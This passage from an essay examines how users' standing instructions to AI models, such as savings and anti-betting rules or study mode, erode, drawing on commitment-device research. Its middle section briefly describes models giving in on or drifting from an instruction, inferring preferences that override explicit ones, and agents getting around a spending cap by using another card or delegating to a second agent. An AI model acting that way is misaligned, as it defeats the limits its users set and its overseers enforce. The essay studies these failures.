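A standing instruction can also stop working without anyone asking to change it, most simply when its text goes missing. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant parts and cuts the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened, or which parts the model can still see. This preference for recent text works against commitments in the same way as the rule on later messages. Instructions that the software adds to every conversation, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, should be much less likely to be lost than a rule Joan mentioned halfway through a long chat.

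A model may drift from an instruction even when the instruction is still in its context. In EshAlora's test, this was rarer than giving in. Claude Sonnet 5 left out the required line once, in an ordinary turn with no trap, and GLM 5.3 left it out twice. Eleven models never left it out. Forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures, since 17 of the 19 models could still recall details such as the dog's name late in the story.

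Thirty turns is short compared with the years a savings rule should last. The task was also easy to keep up, because every correct reply left another copy of the line in the conversation, which made the model more likely to write it again. Joan's betting rule isn't repeated this way. It may go unused for months and then have to work on the evening of a big match. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026) point out in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!* that most earlier studies of stored user profiles assumed that the profile and the user's new messages agree, so those studies may not settle how well her rule would work.

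A rule can also weaken in a third way, through inference. An assistant that remembers past conversations can notice that Joan keeps cancelling her transfers and conclude that she doesn't really want to save. Her cancellations would then have changed her instruction, even though she never asked to change it.

OpenAI has moved to prevent the most obvious version of this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that certain defaults, such as truthfulness, should change only when a user explicitly asks and shouldn't "quietly drift". But these are OpenAI's defaults, not the user's own rules. The October edition of the Model Spec goes further by adding a section on context, summarized in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) from the German technology site KIberblick. The model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user tells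 it to. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. So the model should treat five cancelled transfers as five exceptions and still expect to save on the sixth payday.

One example in that section would help Joan with repairs. In it, an agent pays the user's bills automatically but checks with her first if the payee's bank details have changed. An assistant that took the same approach to savings might notice that Joan's second "payday" deposit came from the expenses department, and ask her before saving another $100.

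The new rules protect explicit instructions, but many commitments aren't quite explicit instructions. If Joan merely remarked that she had given up betting, and ChatGPT stored the remark, it is unclear whether she gave an instruction or reported a fact that her later questions about odds might show to be out of date. The model also has to decide how often to remind Joan of her savings rule. Under the new edition, it should carry over preferences and corrections so that users needn't repeat themselves, according to 日本時事新聞. After Joan has answered "yes, it's intended" on five Fridays, the assistant might therefore stop asking. The savings rule would still be in her settings but would have no effect, because it worked only by prompting the question.

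### Learning the lapses

A good reason to let assistants learn from behavior is that people are poor at writing down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) opens with a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover that they never thought to rule out.

Ellis and Huang tested the two ways of instructing an agent on 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an AI agent that would choose for them. They also made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use those choices to grade the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices twice, once from the participant's earlier choices and once from the prompt. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because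 an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

The agent that saw past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, while the agent that saw the written prompt predicted 71%, a small but statistically significant difference. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. Prompts that an AI wrote after facing the same task did about as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be how people write prompts rather than prompts in general.

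About half of the participants communicated better through choices, a quarter through prompts, and a quarter equally well through either. They couldn't tell which group they were in, and when they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one no more reliably than chance.

This supports looking at what Joan has actually given when an assistant has to interpret her charity rule. It is much less reassuring for her savings rule, because the experiment counts an agent as successful if it predicts what the person later chooses. That measure is reasonable for choices between lotteries, because the participants weren't tempted by anything they had earlier resolved to resist, so their later choices were a fair guide to what they wanted. Joan's later choices include her lapses, and an agent scores as well for predicting a lapse as for predicting a considered decision.

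An assistant that watched Joan on enough Friday paydays, and assumed she had no present bias, would predict her behavior perfectly. It would also conclude that saving the $100 was worth 91 to her, although on Sundays she values it at 130. If it began cancelling transfers on her behalf, it would carry out all her lapses without her having to act, starting with the jacket.

The same method gives the right answer when it is applied to choices Joan makes in advance. If the assistant learned from what she decides on Sundays about future paydays, it would put the value of saving at 130. Its estimate therefore depends heavily on when she made the choices it learns from. An assistant that doesn't separate advance choices from those made on the spot will learn mostly from the latter, because people make those most often.

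Ellis and Huang also found a hint of the same problem within their lotteries. Some of the lottery pairs tested for well-known inconsistencies, such as preferring a certain prize to a larger risky one, then switching when both become less likely by the same proportion. Participants who showed more of these inconsistencies were harder to predict by either method, especially from their prompts, so an agent that learned from their choices improved predictions the most for them. Whether it served them better is debatable, because it may have captured preferences they couldn't put into words or copied mistakes that a written rule would have avoided.

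Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found that when the choices and the prompt conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the written instructions. A user with a standing rule and a record of breaking it might therefore get different treatment from different assistants, even before she makes a request.

### Limits outside the model

A language model has to read, interpret and apply the rules discussed so far, but ordinary software enforces a payment cap. When an agent tries to spend money, the software declines any payment above the limit, even if Joan has convinced the model that tonight is special.

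OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes only the model, while the whole product also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. The 2025 version recommends recording an agent's scope of autonomy in structured fields, such as the maximum cost, the permitted tools and the latest time, so that the platform can check and enforce it. The platform can then enforce a spending limit without relying on the model to interpret an instruction like "don't let me spend too much".

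Although reliable, the software can enforce only rules about things it can measure, such as amounts, payees and times. Even if Joan's bank blocks betting payments, a model still has to apply her rule against betting talk. A spending cap also treats the jacket and the rent the same way.

An agent may also be able to get around an outside limit. If it hits a cap on one card, it might try another card or pass the purchase to a second agent. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That rule still depends on the model following it, so the cap is fully independent of the model only if it covers every way the agent can spend money.

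Enforcing a limit outside the model determines how reliably it applies while it is in force, but not who can change it. Where the limit is optional, as on Robinhood's card, a cardholder who wants to spend more can remove it without persuading the agent.

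## Settings that can be loosened at any moment

A spending limit that a cardholder can remove herself is the weakest kind of commitment, because removing it is free and takes effect immediately. Most standing instructions to AI assistants are no harder to change. The longest record of how people use this freedom comes from HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on websites they choose, most often Facebook and YouTube.

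### Sliding to no intervention

The HabitLab browser extension can intervene when a user opens one of her chosen sites. An easy intervention shows a timer, a medium one hides the news feed until she asks for it, and a hard one closes the tab when a countdown ends. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, had the extension pick interventions at random and found that stricter ones saved more time. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 seconds with a hard one.

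When installing the HabitLab extension, 8,372 users said how strict they wanted it to be. "Easy" was the most common answer and "no intervention" the least common. The extension asked again when they visited the sites they had chosen, and each answer took effect immediately. Kovacs and colleagues followed the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times. Most of them started by choosing some intervention, and many tried several levels, but by their 200th choice, 73% were choosing no intervention.

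A further experiment suggests that many users hadn't given up on cutting down. After choosing a level, 644 users also chose whether HabitLab should ask again on the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. The chosen level applied until then. The most common combination was no intervention now and another question on the next visit. Users who had stopped caring would probably have chosen a week to avoid being asked again so soon.

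The β-δ model predicts that a naive user will keep declining an intervention while asking to be offered it again. Suppose the intervention causes her 10 units of annoyance during a visit and brings 12 units of benefit later. With a β of 0.7, the benefit feels like only 8.4 today, so she declines. When she considers the next visit, β reduces the annoyance and the benefit equally, so the intervention looks worth having. She asks to see the question again because she expects to say yes, but on the next visit she makes the same calculation and declines.

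HabitLab users who settled on having no intervention only occasionally chose anything else afterwards. In a simulation where HabitLab asked users for their choice at most once a week, predicting that they would repeat their last answer was right 92.8% of the time.

HabitLab's results are discouraging for assistants that rely on asking, as in OpenAI's lava cake example. HabitLab showed users a similar question thousands of times. In a test on a random half of visits, the question made no significant difference to how long people stayed on the site. The median user answered it in 1.55 seconds, which leaves little time for reflection. OpenAI's version may do better because it refers to what the user said earlier, while HabitLab asked only how strict it should be this time.

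Asking too often also made people more likely to stop using the extension. Kovacs and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 users to see the question on all, half, a quarter or none of their visits, and tracked how long they kept using the extension, for up to 528 days. Users who saw the question on a quarter of visits dropped out at a rate 22% lower than those who saw it every time (hazard ratio 0.78). But users who never saw it dropped out at about the same rate as those who always did, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that asking occasionally is better than never asking. This is a reason not to make people renew an instruction every time they use it, but the study doesn't identify the best interval.

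### Other explanations for the slide

The 73% is an unreliable measure of how fast free revision destroys a commitment, because some users may have had good reasons to loosen their settings. Kovacs and colleagues think present bias is at work, but they also suggest other explanations. Someone may install HabitLab to get through a deadline and care less about limiting Facebook use once it has passed, in which case loosening the setting is a change of mind. Interventions may also lose their effect with repetition until they are only annoying, and dropping one that no longer works is closer to fixing the setup than abandoning the commitment. Even the "no intervention" setting had a use, since HabitLab described it as just tracking time.

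The sample of 1,240 users may also exaggerate the slide. To answer 200 times, a user had to keep the extension installed and keep visiting the sites she wanted to avoid. The sample could therefore miss users who stopped visiting Facebook because the hard interventions worked. It would also miss those who found the interventions so irritating that they uninstalled HabitLab before reaching 200 answers, even though uninstalling is itself a complete loosening. Users who uninstalled often blamed a mismatch between the difficulty they wanted and the difficulty they got.

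These explanations account less well for the users who kept asking to see the question again. Some may have found the question helpful, as Kovacs and colleagues suggest, although it didn't shorten their visits. Others may have wanted to be able to choose again each time. But a user who keeps wrongly expecting to be stricter next time looks more like the naive Joan than like someone with new priorities. So part of the slide is probably erosion. The study can't show how much, because it didn't establish which choices users later regretted.

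### When switching helps

Free switching gave much better results in a trial of SwitchTube, an app for watching YouTube videos. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *SwitchTube*, first surveyed 606 American YouTube users. About 37% of the goals these users listed were to watch less, while 51% concerned what they watched, such as more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones. A time limit doesn't help with the second kind of goal, and it can block educational videos along with meaningless ones.

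For the trial, 46 people who wanted to change their habits used each of three versions of the app for a week. The Explore version opened with recommendations and played the next video automatically. The Focus version opened with a search box, kept recommendations off by default and had no autoplay. The Switch version let people move between the two whenever they liked. After using the app, participants rated the session from 1 to 7 on three measures.

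| Median across participants | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Switch scored clearly higher than Explore on all three ratings. It also scored higher than Focus on all three, but only the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. So the trial doesn't establish that being able to switch served people's goals better than Focus alone. It does suggest that switching did no obvious harm, even though people could easily have gone straight to the recommendations.

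Participants switched a median of 8.5 times during the week. Some were curious about how the modes differed or wanted to see what was new. Others matched the mode to the occasion. One chose Focus for a search like "flat tire" and Explore for entertainment. In another common pattern, which Lukoff and colleagues hadn't anticipated, people searched in Focus, watched the video they had come for, and then turned on Explore to find related ones.

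The test was gentle in several ways. Explore's recommendations weren't personalized, so they were probably less tempting than YouTube's own. The researchers also made Explore worse on purpose by adding the word "viral" to every search. Everyone used Switch last, after two weeks of practice with the other modes. They used it for only a week, whereas the slide in HabitLab appeared over 200 choices. Participants could also still open the ordinary YouTube app, and the researchers didn't measure whether they opened it more often.

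### Changing purposes and lowering a guard

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given what people were switching between. Each SwitchTube mode is better for some purposes, and a user who turns on Explore after watching a repair video has moved on to a different purpose. HabitLab's levels differ in how hard they make it to give in to a single temptation. A user who goes from hard to none usually wants the same thing from Facebook as before, with fewer obstacles.

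HabitLab's interventions are also a nuisance right away and helpful only later, so present bias makes people more likely to drop them. SwitchTube's Focus mode was more satisfying to use than its Explore mode even in the short run, so people had less reason to leave it. Timing may matter too, because HabitLab put its question to people who had just opened Facebook, while a SwitchTube user in Focus could begin with a search before seeing any recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues think this is why SwitchTube worked, since people with good self-control tend to avoid temptations instead of resisting them.

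One practical sign that a commitment has eroded is that the person loosens a setting and doesn't switch back. Someone who alternates between Focus and Explore is probably using both, while someone who switches from "hard" to "none" and stays there may have removed a safeguard they still need. They may also have outgrown it, and the pattern alone doesn't show which.

A user may also loosen a setting because their purpose has changed, then lapse into the behavior it was meant to prevent. One person interviewed for a later study described turning off a website blocker to study on YouTube, "only to get distracted and waste more time". A blocker that could recognize and allow the study video would have avoided this risk, but one he couldn't turn off would have prevented him from using YouTube to study.

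### Study mode and its off switch

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) listed the ability to turn ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation as one of the mode's main features, under the heading of flexibility. Education Week (2025) reported that the mode would keep guiding a student who asked it for the answer, but that she could switch it off, and that OpenAI had no guardrails against this.

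A student may have good reasons to leave study mode, such as needing a formula she has forgotten or wanting to check her result after finishing a problem. But a student who is tired of thinking about the problem uses the same switch. Unlike Focus in SwitchTube, study mode requires more effort now in return for learning later, so present bias gives her a motive to leave even when she would have wanted herself to stay.

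OpenAI has since given parents some say. In July 2026, it let them make study mode the default for new chats on a linked teenager's account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in August, announced study hours, which parents or teenagers can schedule, and reminders that redirect teenagers toward study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework.

These settings mostly govern how a chat begins. OpenAI says study hours don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager could keep using a chat she opened before they started. It doesn't specify whether she can remove the mode from a new chat once it has begun, but it does say that the control for selecting the mode disappears in eligible school workspaces that require it. OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about whether study hours have replaced the older always-on setting or exist alongside it.

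Parents can change some controls by asking ChatGPT, but OpenAI requires them to change study hours and quiet hours in the settings menu. A teenager can still unlink her account from her parent's, though OpenAI tells the parent if she does.

Parents may not want to rely too heavily on OpenAI's notifications. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that more than a dozen parent-linked accounts produced no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The notice about unlinking is separate from these safety alerts and may work well.

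### What students do when they want the answer

Neither of OpenAI's launch announcements gives figures on how often students turn study mode off. In October, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presented some early findings on how teenagers use its learning tools. But the number of students who use study mode wouldn't show whether being able to turn it off undermines it. That would require data on how often students leave partway through a problem, what they ask for next, and whether they come back.

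Research on other educational assistants gives some idea of what to expect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analyzed 500 conversations between students and AI tools, using GPT-5 to classify student behavior. It reports that 49% ignored the guidance they were given, 21% reworded their questions to avoid it and 18% asked directly for answers. Students also shifted from exploring ideas toward extracting answers around assessments.

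That shift could be present bias, since an approaching deadline makes the effort of learning feel more burdensome, or it could be a sensible response to having less time. Many of these students may not have broken a commitment at all, since ignoring hints that a course designer chose is different from abandoning a rule they set for themselves.

Of the six students who discussed using AI for quizzes in *Relying on LLMs* (2026), a small interview study, four admitted that near a deadline they had copied answers and never gone back to them. With enough time, five preferred to understand the reasoning. All six opposed stopping the AI from giving answers, especially when correcting a finished quiz, where seeing the right answer is part of learning. Two said they would switch to another model if theirs refused. Locking an assistant's settings so that it withholds answers may therefore just send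 students to a different one, and it would also keep them from using it to correct finished quizzes.

Some designers have let students choose a setting but had software check the choice. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a course assistant with separate modes for general questions, homework and practice. Students choose the mode, but the software detects homework questions asked in the wrong one and prompts them to switch. About 54% of conversations took place in homework mode, but that figure includes students who switched after a prompt, so it doesn't measure voluntary restraint. The practice mode, which had no such detection, was less popular.

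OpenAI's homework reminders seem to follow a similar idea. They leave the student free to use the ordinary assistant but make it a little harder to drift into using it just to get answers. Whether that is enough depends partly on how easily the student can dismiss the reminders, and the HabitLab results are discouraging for prompts that people see often.

### An assistant that watches for drift

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing an instruction to an AI assistant that the user can freely revise. The paper's Intent Assistant asks the user what she plans to do on her computer, such as study for an exam, and asks up to two clarifying questions. Every two seconds, a language model compares her screen with that intention. If she drifts for more than about four seconds, the assistant politely suggests going back, and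 it repeats the suggestion every 30 seconds until she does. She can dismiss the messages or press a stop button at any time.

The model compares what is on the screen with the user's stated plan, so it can allow a lecture on YouTube but flag a music video. If the user says she plans to rest and watch videos, it can instead treat opening her work messages as the distraction. This avoids much of the trouble with website blockers, which treat both uses of YouTube alike, so people have to turn off the whole restriction to watch the lecture.

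Choi and colleagues tested the assistant with 22 students and job seekers. Each participant spent a week with each of three tools, in random order: the assistant, a simple app that repeated their stated intention every 25 minutes, and an app that only recorded their activity. Participants were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant, compared with 16.6% with the simple reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intentions with the assistant, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 4.23.

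The difference in off-task time is the larger of the two, but it relies on the same kind of model judgment that triggered the messages. In a separate test, that judgment was right about 88% of the time. The participants' own ratings don't rely on it, and they improved only slightly. Users also found the assistant more disruptive than either of the other apps, and about 40% complained in interviews about interruptions or extra effort.

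Still, the trial suggests that an assistant can help people keep a commitment they are free to drop. Its messages may have worked better than HabitLab's question because they came when a user had strayed from her stated intention and reminded her of it. HabitLab's question let people choose a new level of restraint, including none. The trial's commitments were also much easier to keep than Joan's savings rule. A typical session lasted about 46 minutes, and the user had usually stated her intention just before starting.

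The trial provides weaker evidence about what happens when people use the stop button. Off-task time was counted only while a session was running, so someone who pressed stop and then shopped for an hour would have added nothing to it. Participants were also paid by the hour to keep the apps running and had agreed to at least two hours a day, so they had reasons not to quit that ordinary users wouldn't have.

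Users could also loosen the instruction in a less obvious way, by marking a message as wrong, which made the model more lenient toward similar activity. This is useful when the model has made a mistake, such as treating a search for lecture videos as idle browsing. But a user who wanted to keep watching could mark a correct message as wrong to avoid further interruptions. The trial offers little sign that people did this often. Of the 161 responses they gave, 111 confirmed that the assistant was right, including one that read "you caught me". Corrections lasted only a day, and several participants found it frustrating to repeat them, but the limit also kept a false correction from making the assistant permanently more lenient.

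## Penalties and locks on withdrawal: savings plans

Users in the Intent Assistant trial could press stop without penalty. Savings accounts provide the best evidence on what changes when people must pay to undo a plan or can't undo it at all, because banks record every deposit and researchers have been able to assign different accounts at random. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so they apply most directly to Joan's payday transfer and only loosely to her rule about betting.

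### A locked account in the Philippines

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a savings account that the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao, offered to some of its clients. Each client chose a date or a target amount, which she couldn't change later, and the bank held her money until she reached it. The bank allowed exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but after six months nobody had used one. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients got no financial reward for accepting the lock.

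Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. The researchers also followed a group that received a similar home visit about the value of saving but no offer, and another that received no visit. After a year, clients who got the offer had increased their bank savings by 81% relative to those who got no visit. The increase averaged about $8 per person, including those who turned the account down. Some of it may have come from the visit, since the average gain over the visit-only group was not statistically significant. However, clients who got the offer were 6 percentage points more likely than the visit-only group to have raised their savings by over a fifth.

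Half of the locked accounts received no deposits after the opening one of about $2. The lock kept money in the account but didn't require anyone to add to it. Clients could have arranged automatic transfers like Joan's, but only 2 of the 202 did. Many said they didn't use their other accounts regularly enough to make that worthwhile.

Within the year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen, and the owners left the money in 109 of them. Some may have wanted to keep the lock. Others may not have thought $2 was worth a trip to the bank.

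In a follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) found that after two and a half years the gain had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Even clients who had used the account heavily in the first year didn't keep doing so. The researchers suggest that the bank may need to help clients set a new goal each time, which probably wouldn't be profitable with such small deposits, though an AI assistant could do it at almost no cost.

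The follow-up also found that married women who received the offer gained more say in household decisions. The lock may therefore have appealed to people partly because it protected their money from others. If Joan's brother often asks her for loans, a locked account would let her tell him truthfully that she can't withdraw the money.

### Stricter terms, larger deposits

The Green Bank offered only one degree of strictness, while *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019) compared three. Participants divided money between an ordinary account, which allowed withdrawals at any time, and a commitment account, which restricted them before a goal date. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a 10% penalty for withdrawing early from the commitment account, a 20% penalty, or a ban on early withdrawals. In an earlier version (Beshears,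 Choi and colleagues, 2012), participants chose the goal date and both accounts paid 22% interest a year.

*Self Control and Commitment*, an earlier draft by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, reports that the strictest commitment account attracted the most money when the two accounts paid the same interest. This makes sense for someone who knows she has present bias. Suppose that on payday Joan sees something worth 110 to her, while saving the money feels worth 91. A 10% penalty reduces the 110 to 99, still more than 91, so she withdraws the money and pays the fee. A 20% penalty reduces it to 88, less than 91, so she leaves the money alone and pays nothing. If she foresees this, she will put more of her savings in the stricter account.

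The relationship between penalties and deposits flattened when the commitment account paid more interest than the ordinary one. Beshears and colleagues take this to suggest that their sample also included people who had no present bias or were unaware of it, and who would choose the account for its interest. Still, a higher penalty did not reduce deposits in any of the experiments.

These results look more favorable to locks than Laibson's calculation, in which a sophisticated person refuses a binding deadline because it might fall on a bad day. One difference is that these participants could lock up part of their money and keep the rest available. Joan could similarly lock $60 of each $100. But the size of a deposit shows only how attractive an account is at the start. Someone who deposits money for the interest, without foreseeing her own impatience, may later pay the penalty.

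### A box with a key

In rural Kenya, a savings box that people could open at any time helped them more than one they couldn't open themselves. For *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) worked with 113 local savings clubs and encouraged all members to save for health products such as bed nets. Some members received a metal box with a padlock and its key. Others received the same box, but a program officer kept the key and would open the box only at the shop, once the member had saved enough for the product.

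At least about two thirds of each group had money in the box after a year. Members who held the key spent 66–75% more on preventive health products than the comparison group, which had received the same encouragement but no box. Members without the key did not spend significantly more than the comparison group. The estimated difference in spending between the two box groups is too imprecise to be conclusive, but members with the key were 17 percentage points more likely to reach their savings goals, a significant difference.

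Dupas and Robinson think the lock made people reluctant to put money in, since a family in the area could need cash for a sick child at any time. The box with a key gave people a separate place for money they had set aside for a purpose, which made it easier to turn down a relative or skip a treat. It seems to have worked as a soft commitment by labeling the money. Nearly 40% of its owners were still using it after three years.

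The Kenyan study also found a benefit from one restriction. The club's treasurer held another group's savings, which were reserved for medical emergencies. Members of that group were 12–14 percentage points less likely to have gone without full medical treatment for lack of cash than the comparison group, where the rate was 31%. They could still withdraw money for the emergencies they feared, so they gave up less by accepting the restriction.

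Neither the box with a key nor the locked box had a detectable benefit for the 16% of participants who showed present bias. Dupas and Robinson suggest that these people needed some pressure to make deposits in the first place. In a fourth arrangement, club members contributed to a shared pot at each meeting and took turns receiving a health product. Average spending more than doubled, and the estimate for members with present bias was also large, though too imprecise to rely on. Joan's automatic transfer already makes her deposits, so she may be more likely to benefit from a lock than someone who has to put money in a box by hand.

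After six months, the researchers offered the key to people who still had a locked box, and 75% told the officer to keep it. Only 4% of people who had been given a key were storing it with someone else. Those who left the key with the officer may have valued the lock, but most people in both groups may just have stuck with the arrangement they started with.

The looser arrangement also worked better in a school savings program in Uganda. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) compared an account that paid out in vouchers for school expenses with one that paid out in cash, which was meant for school but could be spent on anything. Children saved more when they expected cash. When the program also reached out to parents, children with the cash account spent more on school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests, a small gain. The voucher account improved neither, and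 neither account affected attendance or enrollment.

### Penalties too small to work

A penalty that is too small to change what a person does can leave her worse off than no commitment at all. Suppose Joan's β is 0.7, as before, but she believes it is 0.75. She expects that on Friday saving will feel worth 97.5, compared with 100 for spending, so she sets a penalty of 3, which she thinks will stop her from spending. She avoids a larger one because an emergency might force her to pay it. On Friday, saving feels worth only 91, while spending is worth 97 after the penalty, so she cancels the transfer. She has saved nothing and is 3 units worse off than if she had never set the penalty. A fully naive Joan would have avoided this loss because she would have seen no need for a penalty.

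Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that many people make this mistake. Working with another rural bank in Mindanao, she recruited 913 people from low-income areas, nearly all of them women. Marketers helped them plan for an expense such as school fees, typically by depositing 150 pesos a week for four or five months. Half were then offered an account that made the plan a contract. If a client fell three installments behind, the bank closed her account, charged her a penalty she had chosen when she signed up, and returned anything left. The penalty went to charity because many people distrusted banks and might have thought this one profited from their failures. A quarter were offered a locked account with the same terms as the Green Bank's.

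| | Installment account with a penalty | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in bank savings, including people who declined | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Kept going | 45% completed the plan | 21% made any deposit after the first |

On average, the installment account raised savings almost three times as much as the lock did, probably because it committed clients to making deposits. But 63 of its 114 clients defaulted. The smallest penalty the bank allowed was 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, and 80% of clients chose the minimum. Most defaulters therefore lost about a day's wage. Thirty-one of the defaulters lost their entire deposits to the penalty, and another 9 lost more than half.

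Bad luck doesn't explain most of the defaults. If clients had signed up sensibly and then run into emergencies, they would have dropped out gradually. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, and few clients defaulted after making more than five deposits. Participants reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, far too low to explain why 31% of clients quit at the start.

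The survey results fit the idea that these clients had underestimated their present bias. Anett John combined a standard test of present bias with a question about how tempted people expected to be by restaurant vouchers. Among people with present bias, those who expected little temptation were more likely to sign up and then default. Those who expected a lot of temptation tended not to sign up, or to choose larger penalties if they did. This is a rough measure of self-knowledge, and the results on penalties come from only 109 clients. Women with less say over household money also defaulted more often, so some may have discovered that their families wouldn't let them set the money aside.

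Clients seem to have learned from the experience. When the bank offered a second round, about two thirds of those who had completed their plans signed up again, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. The completers' gains may also have outweighed the defaulters' losses. Anett John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have reimbursed all the penalties for 223 pesos each, about 8% of their average savings goal. But no one was reimbursed, and the clients who lost their deposits could hardly afford to lose that money to learn about themselves.

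If a bank's assistant asked Joan to choose her own penalty for cancelling a transfer, she might well pick the smallest one. That would be the riskiest choice if she only partly understands why she cancels.

### Plans that rely on inertia

Save More Tomorrow, a program designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, raised workers' savings without a lock or a penalty. Workers agreed in advance to put part of their future pay raises into a retirement plan and could leave at any time. As Ashraf and colleagues summarize the results, most kept the arrangement when a raise came, and participants' savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. The workers had chosen to join, so some might have saved more anyway, but coworkers who didn't join increased their savings less or not at all when they got raises.

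The program uses present bias in two ways. When a worker joins, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so present bias doesn't push her toward spending over saving. Once she has joined, leaving takes some effort now, and she may put that off just as Joan put off fixing her charity rule. Her take-home pay also doesn't have to fall, because the extra savings come out of a raise.

Many employers have since built a version of this into their retirement plans. They enroll new employees automatically, and some also raise each employee's savings rate every year unless she opts out. American law now requires both features in most newly established workplace plans. An early study found that about 85% of employees accepted the annual increases when these were the default, but the data for most of the plans it covered ended before the first increase was due.

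In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. They counted the money employees still had in the retirement system after leaving their jobs, and converted it to an equivalent steady savings rate.

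Automatic enrollment alone raised this rate by 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Adding automatic increases to an existing enrollment policy raised it by 0.2%, and introducing both at once raised it by 0.8%. The average gain across the nine firms was 0.6%, compared with 2.6% under assumptions suggested by earlier research.

Broken commitments don't explain all of the shortfall. Employees who weren't enrolled automatically tended to raise their savings over time, so the automatic policies partly brought forward saving that would have happened anyway. Many employees also left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.

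The other causes are more like Joan's problem. In a larger set of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first annual increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. When people left a job, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Some of these withdrawals weren't voluntary, because employers can close accounts holding less than $1,000. But Choi and colleagues also cite a model in which present bias first makes automatic saving effective and later undoes it. A worker who never gets around to leaving the plan keeps saving until she changes jobs, when she can easily withdraw the money.

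Nine firms is a small sample, and opt-outs may be less common elsewhere. In savings plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, about 60% of employees accepted the annual increases. Choi and colleagues suspect the increases were more noticeable at the firms they studied. When they recalculated their estimates using Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the gains rose to 0.9% of income for automatic increases alone and 1.1% for both features together, still well below the early expectations.

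Plan administrators also differ in how they interpret a change. At Voya and Empower, two other large administrators, an employee who changes her savings rate also cancels her future annual increases. Vanguard asks whether she wants the increases to continue, with her previous answer already filled in. If an assistant treated Joan's Friday message the way Voya and Empower treat a new savings rate, skipping one payday would end the savings rule.

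### When leaving takes one sentence

Inertia protects a soft commitment only while changing it takes effort or attention. A worker who wants to stop saving has to find the plan's website, log in and work out which form applies. Choi and colleagues describe another economist's model in which a switching cost equivalent to $250 helps explain why employees keep their employer's default. Joan can cancel her savings rule by typing six words to her assistant while she is looking at the jacket. If workers kept saving largely because stopping was a nuisance, her rule should hold up less well than a similar instruction to a payroll department.

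This is an inference from how workplace plans seem to work. No experiment covered here compares cancellations through an assistant with cancellations through a form. The difference could be small for people who rarely think about their transfers, because much of inertia is probably inattention, and an assistant that quietly moves the $100 every payday doesn't draw their attention to it.

If the assistant asked Joan "Shall I go ahead?" on Friday morning before each transfer, she could catch mistakes, but the message would also invite her to cancel on the day she is most tempted to, and make saying no as easy as saying yes. If noticeable increases prompt more workers to opt out, as Choi and colleagues suspect, these messages could also lead Joan to cancel more often. A Sunday summary of the coming week's transfers would give her the same chance to correct mistakes when she is less tempted to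 spend the money.

Reducing effort can also help people save. A worker who changes jobs often has to start again at the lowest savings rate, and Choi and colleagues suggest carrying her old rate over to the new employer. An assistant that had Joan's rule stored could set it up again on her first payday in a new job. If she asked, it could also fill in the form to cash out her old retirement account.

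## Waiting periods and one-way changes: self-exclusion and usage limits

Joan can cancel her savings rule immediately with six words. A designer could keep that command but delay its effect, so that the assistant accepts her request on Friday and acts on it on Saturday. This delay is called a notice period. Some restrictions follow a one-way rule, in which a request to loosen them has a notice period but a request to tighten them takes effect immediately. British gambling companies have to follow such a rule, and a few phone apps also use delays.

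### Why a delay helps

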